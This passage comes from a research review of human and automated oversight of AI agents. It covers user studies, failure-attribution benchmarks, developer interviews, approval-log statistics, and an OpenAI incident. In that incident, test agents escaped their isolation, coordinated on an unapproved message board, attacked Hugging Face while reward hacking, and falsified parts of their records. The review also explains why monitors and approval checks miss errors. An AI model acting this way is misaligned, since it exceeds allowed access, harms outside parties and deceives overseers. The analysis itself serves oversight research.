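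Altogether, 16 of the 31 results were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't report how the agent would have done alone, so the figure doesn't show whether the participants improved its results. The count also depends on what is considered wrong. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought that was good enough.

### Three kinds of summary

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, particularly when they came back to a task after doing something else. For the second study, the researchers therefore made three shorter displays by hand:

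- **Flowchart** shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation** explains the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots.
- **Specification** lists the requirements that a right answer must meet, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions that the agent made.

Participants saw a finished task and decided whether the answer was correct. They could always open the full trace. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

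| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

Specification did best but took the longest. Each display had its own three tasks, so the wrong answers in Specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. Even if the tasks had been equally hard, the difference between 9 and 15 would be weak evidence (Fisher's test, p of about 0.14).

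Participants liked Specification best on average and the full Magentic-UI trace least. But eight of them also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, and they put the full trace first because of its detail.

### Why a sensible process is persuasive

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Participants also gave this kind of reason when they were right.

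People have good reason to doubt an answer reached by a foolish process, but much less reason to believe one because the process was sensible, since an agent can follow a good plan and still get a step wrong. On the aquarium task, a good plan is to look up the two kinds of price, multiply the daily price by four visits and subtract. A flowchart of that plan would look the same whether the agent had read the child's price on the website or guessed it.

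Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and its process looks sensible in 95% of the runs with right answers and 80% of the runs with wrong ones. Someone who sees a sensible process should raise their estimate that the answer is right from 50% to only about 54%. These percentages are invented, but a sensible process is weak evidence of a right answer whenever most failures come from carrying out a good plan badly.

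Screenshots can mislead people in a similar way. They show the evidence the agent found, but not the page it never opened or the part it never scrolled to. Some participants took the presence of screenshots as a sign that the answer was right. A participant in the third study said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

Such omissions seem to be common. Annotators at Atla, a company that sells tools for evaluating agents, labelled failed runs of a web research agent and found that planning errors were the most common kind, especially skipped actions such as failing to scroll down a page (Sashank, 2025, *Why Deep Research Agents Fail*). A display could address this by stating what the agent looked for and did not find, which several of the Magentic-UI participants asked for.

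### A faster check that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers by an agent running on GPT-5, four with the new display and four with a copy of the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

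| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper gives only averages and percentages, but the counts can be worked out from them. Participants made 35 correct judgements with the original display and 37 with the new one. Both extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers, so the new display did not raise the share of wrong answers that participants caught.

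The researchers measure these differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, with a small correction for small samples. Participants took 41 seconds less to catch an error, and the times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. This gives a *g* of −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction, which is negative because the time fell. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

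| Outcome | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to catch an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study can't rule out either. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes zero. The time and confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the judgements are independent, although several came from the same person.

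Researchers would need a much larger study to settle whether such a display helps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 70%, they would need about 140 judgements of wrong answers per display, even if the judgements were all independent. This study had 24. Twelve participants are enough to show that users miss certain errors and how they explain their decisions, and the researchers used the first two studies for that purpose.

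The new display may have increased confidence because it put a green tick next to each requirement that the trace recorded as met, even when the trace was wrong. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere, much as the programmers reran the supplied example.

The comparison may understate the new display's benefit, since participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves. But the researchers wrote the requirements and annotations by hand. A real product would have to generate them with a language model, which would make mistakes.

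### How a language model finds the mistake

An LLM judge can read far more transcripts than a person. The experts who labelled Who&When needed about 27 minutes per run. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) estimates that analysing 1,228 failed runs with its automated method cost about $1.90 in total.

The judge receives the task, the transcript and a question. Cemri and colleagues asked theirs which of 14 failure modes a run contained. On Who&When, the judge has to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. The three basic methods are:

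- to read the whole transcript and answer once;
- to go through it step by step and stop at the first decisive mistake;
- to decide which half contains the mistake, then divide that half again until one step is left.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a map of which steps in the run used information from which earlier steps. Its judge builds this map first, then lists suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what they affected, and chooses one as decisive.

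In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out of the top ten and included the one below it. The team answered five at step 19, but the correct answer was six. Like the human annotators, the method identified step 16 as the source of the error, because the table retrieved at step 12 was correct and the final answer only repeated the mistake.

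The table shows how the methods did on all 184 Who&When runs with the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

The map nearly triples the share of runs in which the judge names the exact step, compared with reading the whole transcript at once, but it barely helps the judge get within three steps. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole transcript was slightly better by that second measure, at 72.8% compared with 69.0% for the map. The map may therefore add little for an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but a program that automatically restarts a run from the faulty step needs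 the exact one.

Getting within three steps is also easier than it sounds, because most of the runs are short. In a ten-step run, a guess of step 5 is within three steps of every step from 2 to 8, which is seven of the ten.

Guo and colleagues got different results from the same simple method. Their judge read the whole transcript at once and picked from a list of the steps. It named the exact step in 24.1% of the Magentic-One runs and 50.0% of the CaptainAgent runs, or about 42% overall. Models that have to write out a step number may sometimes miscount, which would explain why the judges Deng and colleagues tested were so often off by one.

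Guo and colleagues' full method reached 31.0% and 54.0%. It examines how each step used the information it received, to distinguish the agent that introduced an error from those that passed it on. In their example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. An agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the error.

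A judge can also learn from examples. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failed runs in which a program had identified the decisive mistake, either by planting an error or by changing a step and replaying the rest. The trained model beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

No judge should be expected to match the human labels every time, because the experts were unsure about many of them and sometimes more than one step can reasonably be blamed for a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents an expert-built benchmark that allows for several views of the same failure. A judge that names a different step from the Who&When label may have found another real mistake.

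TRAIL instead asks the judge to find every error in a run. According to *CatchBench* (2026), it contains 148 transcripts of research and coding agents, in which people marked 841 errors, an average of about 5.7 per transcript. TRAIL scores the judge separately on identifying the types of error, locating them, and getting both right. A judge that finds the step where an agent misread a result but labels the error as fabrication gets credit only for the location.

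### Planted errors and giveaway words

Human labels are slow to produce and open to dispute, so researchers also plant errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs. A program made each one by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run, introducing an error, and letting the run continue, so the researchers know where the error is.

Judges do much better on these runs. Deng and colleagues' method named the exact step in 76% to 80% of 300 sampled runs, depending on the model, compared with 49% to 53% on Who&When. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the simple method found 78.7% of planted errors in Magentic-One runs but only 24.1% of natural ones. Length probably explains part of the gap. Natural Magentic-One runs have a median of more than 30 steps, and accuracy on runs with planted errors was much lower when the agents took more than seven steps.

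Planted errors may also be easier to recognise from their wording. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting program on runs from two of the agent systems in the collection. The program was given one step of the agent's reasoning at a time, without the task or any other step, so it could not detect contradictions between steps. It still found 95% to 100% of the planted errors, using common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

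In one of the two systems, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained two language models on these runs to find the error. Both scored 99.7% or more, about 41 percentage points above GPT-4.1, which had no such training. When they added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of general-purpose judges fell by at most 9. The trained judges had learned to find where the reasoning stopped, which would not help them with a real failure.

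Xu and Gao also tested a collection that mixes planted and natural failures. The judge saw each run one turn at a time and had to flag the first faulty turn as it appeared.

| Reader | Planted errors found (of 108) | Natural errors found (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Word-counting program that sees only the current turn | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

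The word-counting program and GPT-4.1 both score 50.3% over the whole collection, but only GPT-4.1 is much use on natural failures. The kind of task may also matter, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the failures in tasks with tools were natural.

The choice of score can hide just as much about how well a judge performs. In a third collection, the judge had to name every agent at fault. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, and blaming every agent every time scored 49.2%. When only a perfectly correct list counted, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

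Given these results, a high score on planted errors is weak evidence of how well a judge will do on an agent's own mistakes. But they don't show that every trained judge relies on such clues. *AgenTracer* was trained partly on planted errors, yet it showed its advantage on Who&When, where the failures are natural.

### When the judge misses what the agent missed

Who&When tells the judge that the run failed. An overseer usually doesn't know that and needs the judge to pick out which runs to look at, which is a harder task. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, a judge that wasn't given the outcomes caught fewer than a third of the runs that had already locked in.

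A judge that flags suspicious steps will also raise many false alarms. On Who&When, 11.9% of the decisions flagged by Guo and colleagues' method were the decisive mistake, compared with 5.2% of unflagged decisions. Even in these runs, which were already known to have failed, someone who followed up every flag would examine about eight decisions for each decisive mistake found.

A judge is most likely to repeat the agent's mistake when it has the same information and makes the same assumptions. Suppose the treasurer asks a second language model to review the transcript of the run that produced £1,380. If the transcript doesn't show the contents of the file, the judge can't see the two entries with currency signs. It might still object that the script skips amounts or that nobody counted the rows. But if it shares the agent's assumption that every amount is a plain number, it will approve the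 script for the same reason the agent wrote it.

Using a different model as the judge may help if its assumptions are different, but the judge still needs to be able to open the file and count the rows. None of the Who&When tests described here compares judges from the agent's own model family with judges from others, so they don't show how much the choice of model matters.

Automated judges make many of their mistakes with the necessary evidence in view. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) examined failures of automated oversight. The evidence was in view in 69% to 81% of the failures in two of its tests, and in all of the failures in a third. For one judge model, 10% to 24% of the failures in the first two tests happened because the judge's display left out relevant parts of a file.

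Wang and colleagues suggest that an independent judge could catch most errors by reading the evidence that agents left unused. There is reason for caution because this is an estimate of what a judge could see, and judges, like agents, evidently ignore some of the evidence they can see.

### Stepping in during a run

An overseer who finds a mistake while the agent is still working may be able to save the run. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier studies of three systems, including Magentic-UI itself, in which a person and an agent working together did better than the agent alone. But in their own first study, most participants never noticed the wrong assumption about where the family lived. Two participants noticed it and asked for resident prices, but Magentic-UI did not manage to supply them to both. Participants wanted to return to the faulty step, change it and continue from there.

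Atla tested correction more directly on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that mostly require browsing the web. Critics, either people or language models, watched the agent's steps and could correct it before it failed. Sashank reports that human critics raised the success rate from 58.6% to 78.6%. The two language models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, made almost no difference.

The human result is encouraging but hard to interpret. Atla says it used solvable questions that the agent had failed ten times out of ten, yet it reports a starting success rate of 58.6%. That is close to the agent's success rate on the whole set of questions, about 60%, so the percentages probably describe the whole set. If so, the critics rescued about half of the runs that would otherwise have failed.

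The account also leaves out the number of questions and whether the critics knew the right answers. Someone who knows the answer will see much sooner that an agent is making a mistake. If the critics saw only the questions that the agent always got wrong, they may also have had reason to expect a failure. Atla has a commercial interest in showing that errors can be found and fixed.

In a related test, several of Atla's annotators independently marked the step after which an agent could no longer recover. They usually chose exactly the same step, with an agreement score (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. People may therefore agree fairly well on this point, but the annotators were reviewing runs they knew had failed, which is easier than recognising the moment as it happens.

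The models used as critics are now old, and newer ones may do better. Sashank mentions early gains of 10% to 20% on a customer service benchmark when the critics were given a narrower task.

Diagnosing a failure after a run has ended can still help with later runs. Deng and colleagues fed their judge's findings into Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past transcripts into written instructions for an agent. The agent's accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. However, on Who&When, the same judging method identifies the exact step only about half the time.

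## How deployed agents are supervised

Studies of agents in ordinary use can show how people check the agents' work, how much they leave unchecked and, when a failure is discovered, how long it went unnoticed. They can't measure what share of failures people catch, because often nobody knows which results are wrong. In the experiments with human overseers, the researchers could measure that share because they knew which results were wrong.

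### What 17 developers do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The hour-long interviews took place in July and August 2025. Most of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Developers at other companies were more reluctant to talk, partly because of confidentiality agreements.

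The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions for it, restricted its settings and kept lists of things it must never delete. One developer called the instruction file his most important asset, while another had barely changed the default settings. They also drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into small ones. When the agent missed the point, one developer wrote the crucial lines of code himself. A catch rate does not count the failures this work prevents.

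The people overseeing agents rarely watched them work. In production software, they mostly gave an agent small tasks, which one developer said took "a few dozen seconds to a minute", so they could wait for the result. Those who looked at the agent's reasoning mostly skimmed it. Some took an unusually long run or conversation as a sign of trouble. That cue would help with an agent that repeats a failed command, but not with the treasurer's agent that submitted £1,380, which would have finished quickly.

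Interrupting an agent didn't always help either. One developer redirected an agent but it did not get back on track, so he had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line, because colleagues might rely on his understanding of the code when making decisions. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

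Participants found review hard because they had not written the code. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size. When they found a mistake and asked the agent to fix it, they felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts. An overseer who catches a failure may therefore have to review the work a second time, which makes it tempting to ignore small doubts.

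### Four shortcuts

The developers relied on four rules of thumb to save time. The last column of the table shows how each rule could let the treasurer's wrong total go unnoticed.

| What the developer relies on | Why it saves time | How £1,380 could get through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | A plan is shorter than the code | The plan is to add up every payment, but the script skips two |
| Passing tests | Test results are quick to read | No test includes a currency sign |
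| A quick look at summaries and code | Skimming takes much less time than reading | The summary and the outline of the script both look normal |
| The agent's judgement on unfamiliar subjects | A proper check would mean learning the subject first | The treasurer can't read the script |

Overseers can rely on the plan only if the agent follows it. A plan, like the flowcharts in the Magentic-UI study, can look sensible even when the agent carries it out badly.

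Several of the developers knew that a passing result is only as reliable as the tests. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests captured every requirement. That is reasonable in principle, but the checks supplied for the billing task left out refunds, and real tests can have similar gaps.

The developer who skimmed his agent's work compared what it did with the reasons it gave. This can expose an agent that does something other than what it says, but not a mistake in its reasoning if its actions match that reasoning.

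People who trust an agent on unfamiliar subjects check its work least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer reviewed every line of a feature and released it because the lines "looked legit" to him, though he had not known the programming language a month earlier.

Another developer gave the same instructions to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Agreement is stronger evidence when the agents tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and two wrong answers match half the time, both agents are right in 64% of cases and agree on a wrong answer in 2%. An answer they agree on is then right about 97% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and their answer is right only 80% of the time.

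Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations to a workload that nobody could review in full. They may be right, but they did not inspect the code that the developers accepted, so the interviews don't show how many failures got through. The participants were also describing their own habits to a researcher. They were experienced users at well-resourced companies, and less experienced users may well check less.

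### Limits that organisations set

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Of the survey responses, 86 were about systems in production or in a pilot, and these systems covered 26 fields, including banking and healthcare.

Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said it takes fewer than five.

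Stopping an agent after ten steps limits how much it can build on a mistake, but doesn't ensure that anyone notices the mistake. In the coding runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the decisive error had occurred by step 7 in half of the failures, while the median first visible sign came at about step 16. Someone checking at step 10 would often have seen no sign of a mistake that had already happened. The comparison is rough because most of the interviewed teams had their agents follow a fixed sequence of tasks, and a step in that sequence may be quite different from a terminal command.

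Human checking is common among the systems in the study, but it may not be their main method of evaluation. The study's most quoted figure is that 74% of the systems depend primarily on human evaluation, but this comes from only 31 respondents, who could choose several methods. About 23 of them chose human evaluation, and about half also used an LLM judge. The figure also includes checks during development, so it is not the share of results that a person reads.

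Some teams accepted that they would miss failures and set limits that reduce the damage but don't make failures easier to notice. One let its agent investigate faults in live systems but not change anything, so it only produced a report for an engineer. Another had engineers decide whether to carry out the agent's recommendations. Several released their agents to employees first, because mistakes there would do less harm and experts were nearby.

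In some fields, builders learn about an agent's mistakes only much later. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and the team gets feedback from financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. The team can discover a mistake this way only if someone traces the loss or delay back to the agent.

Pan and colleagues caution against reading their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They recruited many respondents through their own professional networks, and companies chose whether to take part. The survey is also about a year old, and users have since given some agents more freedom.

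### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic can observe users' behaviour directly in the logs of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026, when the default setting required users to approve each action. Users could switch to automatic approval, and could interrupt the agent at any time.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
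|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approved fewer actions one by one than less experienced users did, but interrupted the agent more often, in about one turn in 11 instead of one in 20. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users were still supervising the agent, but had moved from approving each action to stepping in when something went wrong.

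That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may also have been more willing than others to use automatic approval from the start.

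Many interruptions also had nothing to do with a wrong action. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. In others, they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they corrected the agent or gave it missing context in about 3% of turns. Claude classified the interruptions, so the shares are approximate.

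Most turns are too short for much supervision. The median lasted about 45 seconds, which fits the small tasks the interviewed developers described. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

People also seem less involved in more complex work. Anthropic sampled individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. However, some people may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see them.

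### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

Anthropic has since argued that people pay little attention to the approvals they give, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. In August, Anthropic began making an automatic check the default, in place of individual approvals, on several subscription plans. Anthropic has an interest in these figures because they support a change to its own product.

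An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that users are careless. Suppose two users each see 1,000 requests, including 30 for commands they should refuse.

| Invented example | User who reads every request | User who refuses 3% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 970 | 970 |
| Bad commands refused | 30 of 30 | About 1 of 30 |
| Harmless commands refused | 0 | About 29 |

Two reviewers can each approve 97% of an agent's commands, even if one catches every bad command and the other catches almost none. Supervisors can only tell them apart if they know which commands were bad. Anthropic knew this in an experiment where it planted a dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it.

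Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people push back when the agent asks them about something they care about. But a user can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Some of the difference could come from the work rather than the method of approval, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

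The automatic check screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. A script that adds up 46 payments instead of 48 is none of these, so the check probably wouldn't block it.

### What the logs leave out

A log records a user's interruptions, but not the failures that should have prompted one and didn't. If the treasurer accepts the wrong figure of £1,380 and closes the program, her session looks much like one in which she accepts the correct figure of £1,440. If she learns from a bank statement a week later that £60 is missing, the log won't show that either.

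This makes some encouraging trends hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have made fewer mistakes, or silent failures may have replaced some visible ones. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and it may well have counted a session as a success when nobody objected to a plausible wrong result. More silent failures and fewer visible ones would therefore have reduced interventions, and the measured success rate could still have risen.

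The August 2026 change of default also makes later logs harder to compare with earlier ones. In the February study, users had to choose automatic approval. Now many users who never change their settings will have an automatic check, so the logs will be weaker evidence of how much users trust the agent.

### How OpenAI found out about its own agents

Incident reports can show how long a serious failure went unnoticed. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Agents in these tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not working for customers, but nobody had planted the failure, so people had to notice it from ordinary warning signs.

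METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined an attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so the attack grew out of reward hacking.

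The table combines the dates in OpenAI's technical report with outside accounts of what Hugging Face did. The signs in May, June and early July came from earlier runs where agents misbehaved in similar ways.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team inside OpenAI | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board in early July |
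| June 27 | A monitoring tool, then OpenAI's responders | Unusual scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to a test and advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | A monitoring system, then OpenAI's responders | An internal service had stopped working | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7 |
| About July 11 | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its systems | It ended the attack by July 13 and disclosed it on July 16 |
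| July 19 | OpenAI | Suspicious internal activity | OpenAI investigated |
| July 20 | OpenAI | Contact with Hugging Face about exposed credentials | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and began to contain them |

The break-in lasted from July 11 to 13, so OpenAI made the connection nine days after it began and a week after it ended. Hugging Face noticed much sooner. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection at about July 11. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know whose agents were responsible.

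OpenAI found the source partly by luck. As Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI was investigating by then and might have made the connection anyway, though perhaps later.

The earlier warnings failed even though there were signals to notice. In June, the responders worked out that agents in a test were using an internal service as a message board, but the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board a week later. The responders may have found the scanning unremarkable because the test was about hacking. In July, the signal was an outage, which is easy to see. OpenAI repaired what it had found, but agents in new tests were exchanging messages again on July 8.

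Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in their failed multi-agent runs, where the transcript often contained evidence of the error but no agent acted on it. In an organisation, too, one team can have the evidence while another has the authority to act. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The amount of evidence was also a problem. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. A failed action is normally easy to see, but thousands of them can hide the few that matter. METR's team of three had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

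In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of what they did, though only on a small scale. Comparing an agent's claims with its transcript isn't a dependable way to expose a fabricated report if the agent can alter the transcript. In that case, the overseer needs a record that the agent can't access.

The dates on which OpenAI noticed things come from OpenAI itself. METR did not examine the company's investigation or confirm the claims in its report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. But the public disclosures support the main point, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. OpenAI also argues that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. No outside investigator has confirmed this, but if it is right, its customers'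 agents would be easier to catch than these were.

### Why incidents can't give a catch rate

An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it, traces it to an agent and reports it. Ten public incidents could be all that occurred or ten out of a thousand, so counting them doesn't show what share of failures people catch.

Known incidents also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose people discover half of all serious failures after a week and the other half after a year. Anyone who looked only at failures discovered within three months would conclude that detection always takes a week. The nine-day delay comes from one case that people discovered, and failures that nobody has found yet could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

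The failures that come to light are also unusual. Hugging Face had its own reasons to look for intruders when it was attacked. A wrong figure in a report usually affects people who aren't looking for errors, and someone who relies on it may never connect a later loss with the agent.

A closer search can turn up more incidents. OpenAI's report on the July attack also describes agents using other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, during work that OpenAI considers unrelated. Outsiders rarely have the access needed to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. According to the news site The Decoder, METR says this would take deep access, including the ability to run automated classifiers over the training data.

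For routine work, an organisation can estimate what share of errors its checks catch by rechecking a random sample of the results it has accepted. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed already do something similar. They use an LLM judge to send low-confidence results to experts, who also review a random share of the high-confidence ones.

In a hypothetical example, users catch 40 wrong results and accept another 1,000. Experts recheck 50 of the accepted results at random and find three errors, or 6%. That suggests about 60 errors among all the accepted results, so users would have caught about 40% of all errors. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only three errors, and it overstates the share that users catch if the experts also miss some. But it includes results that nobody complained about, which usage logs and incident reports leave out.
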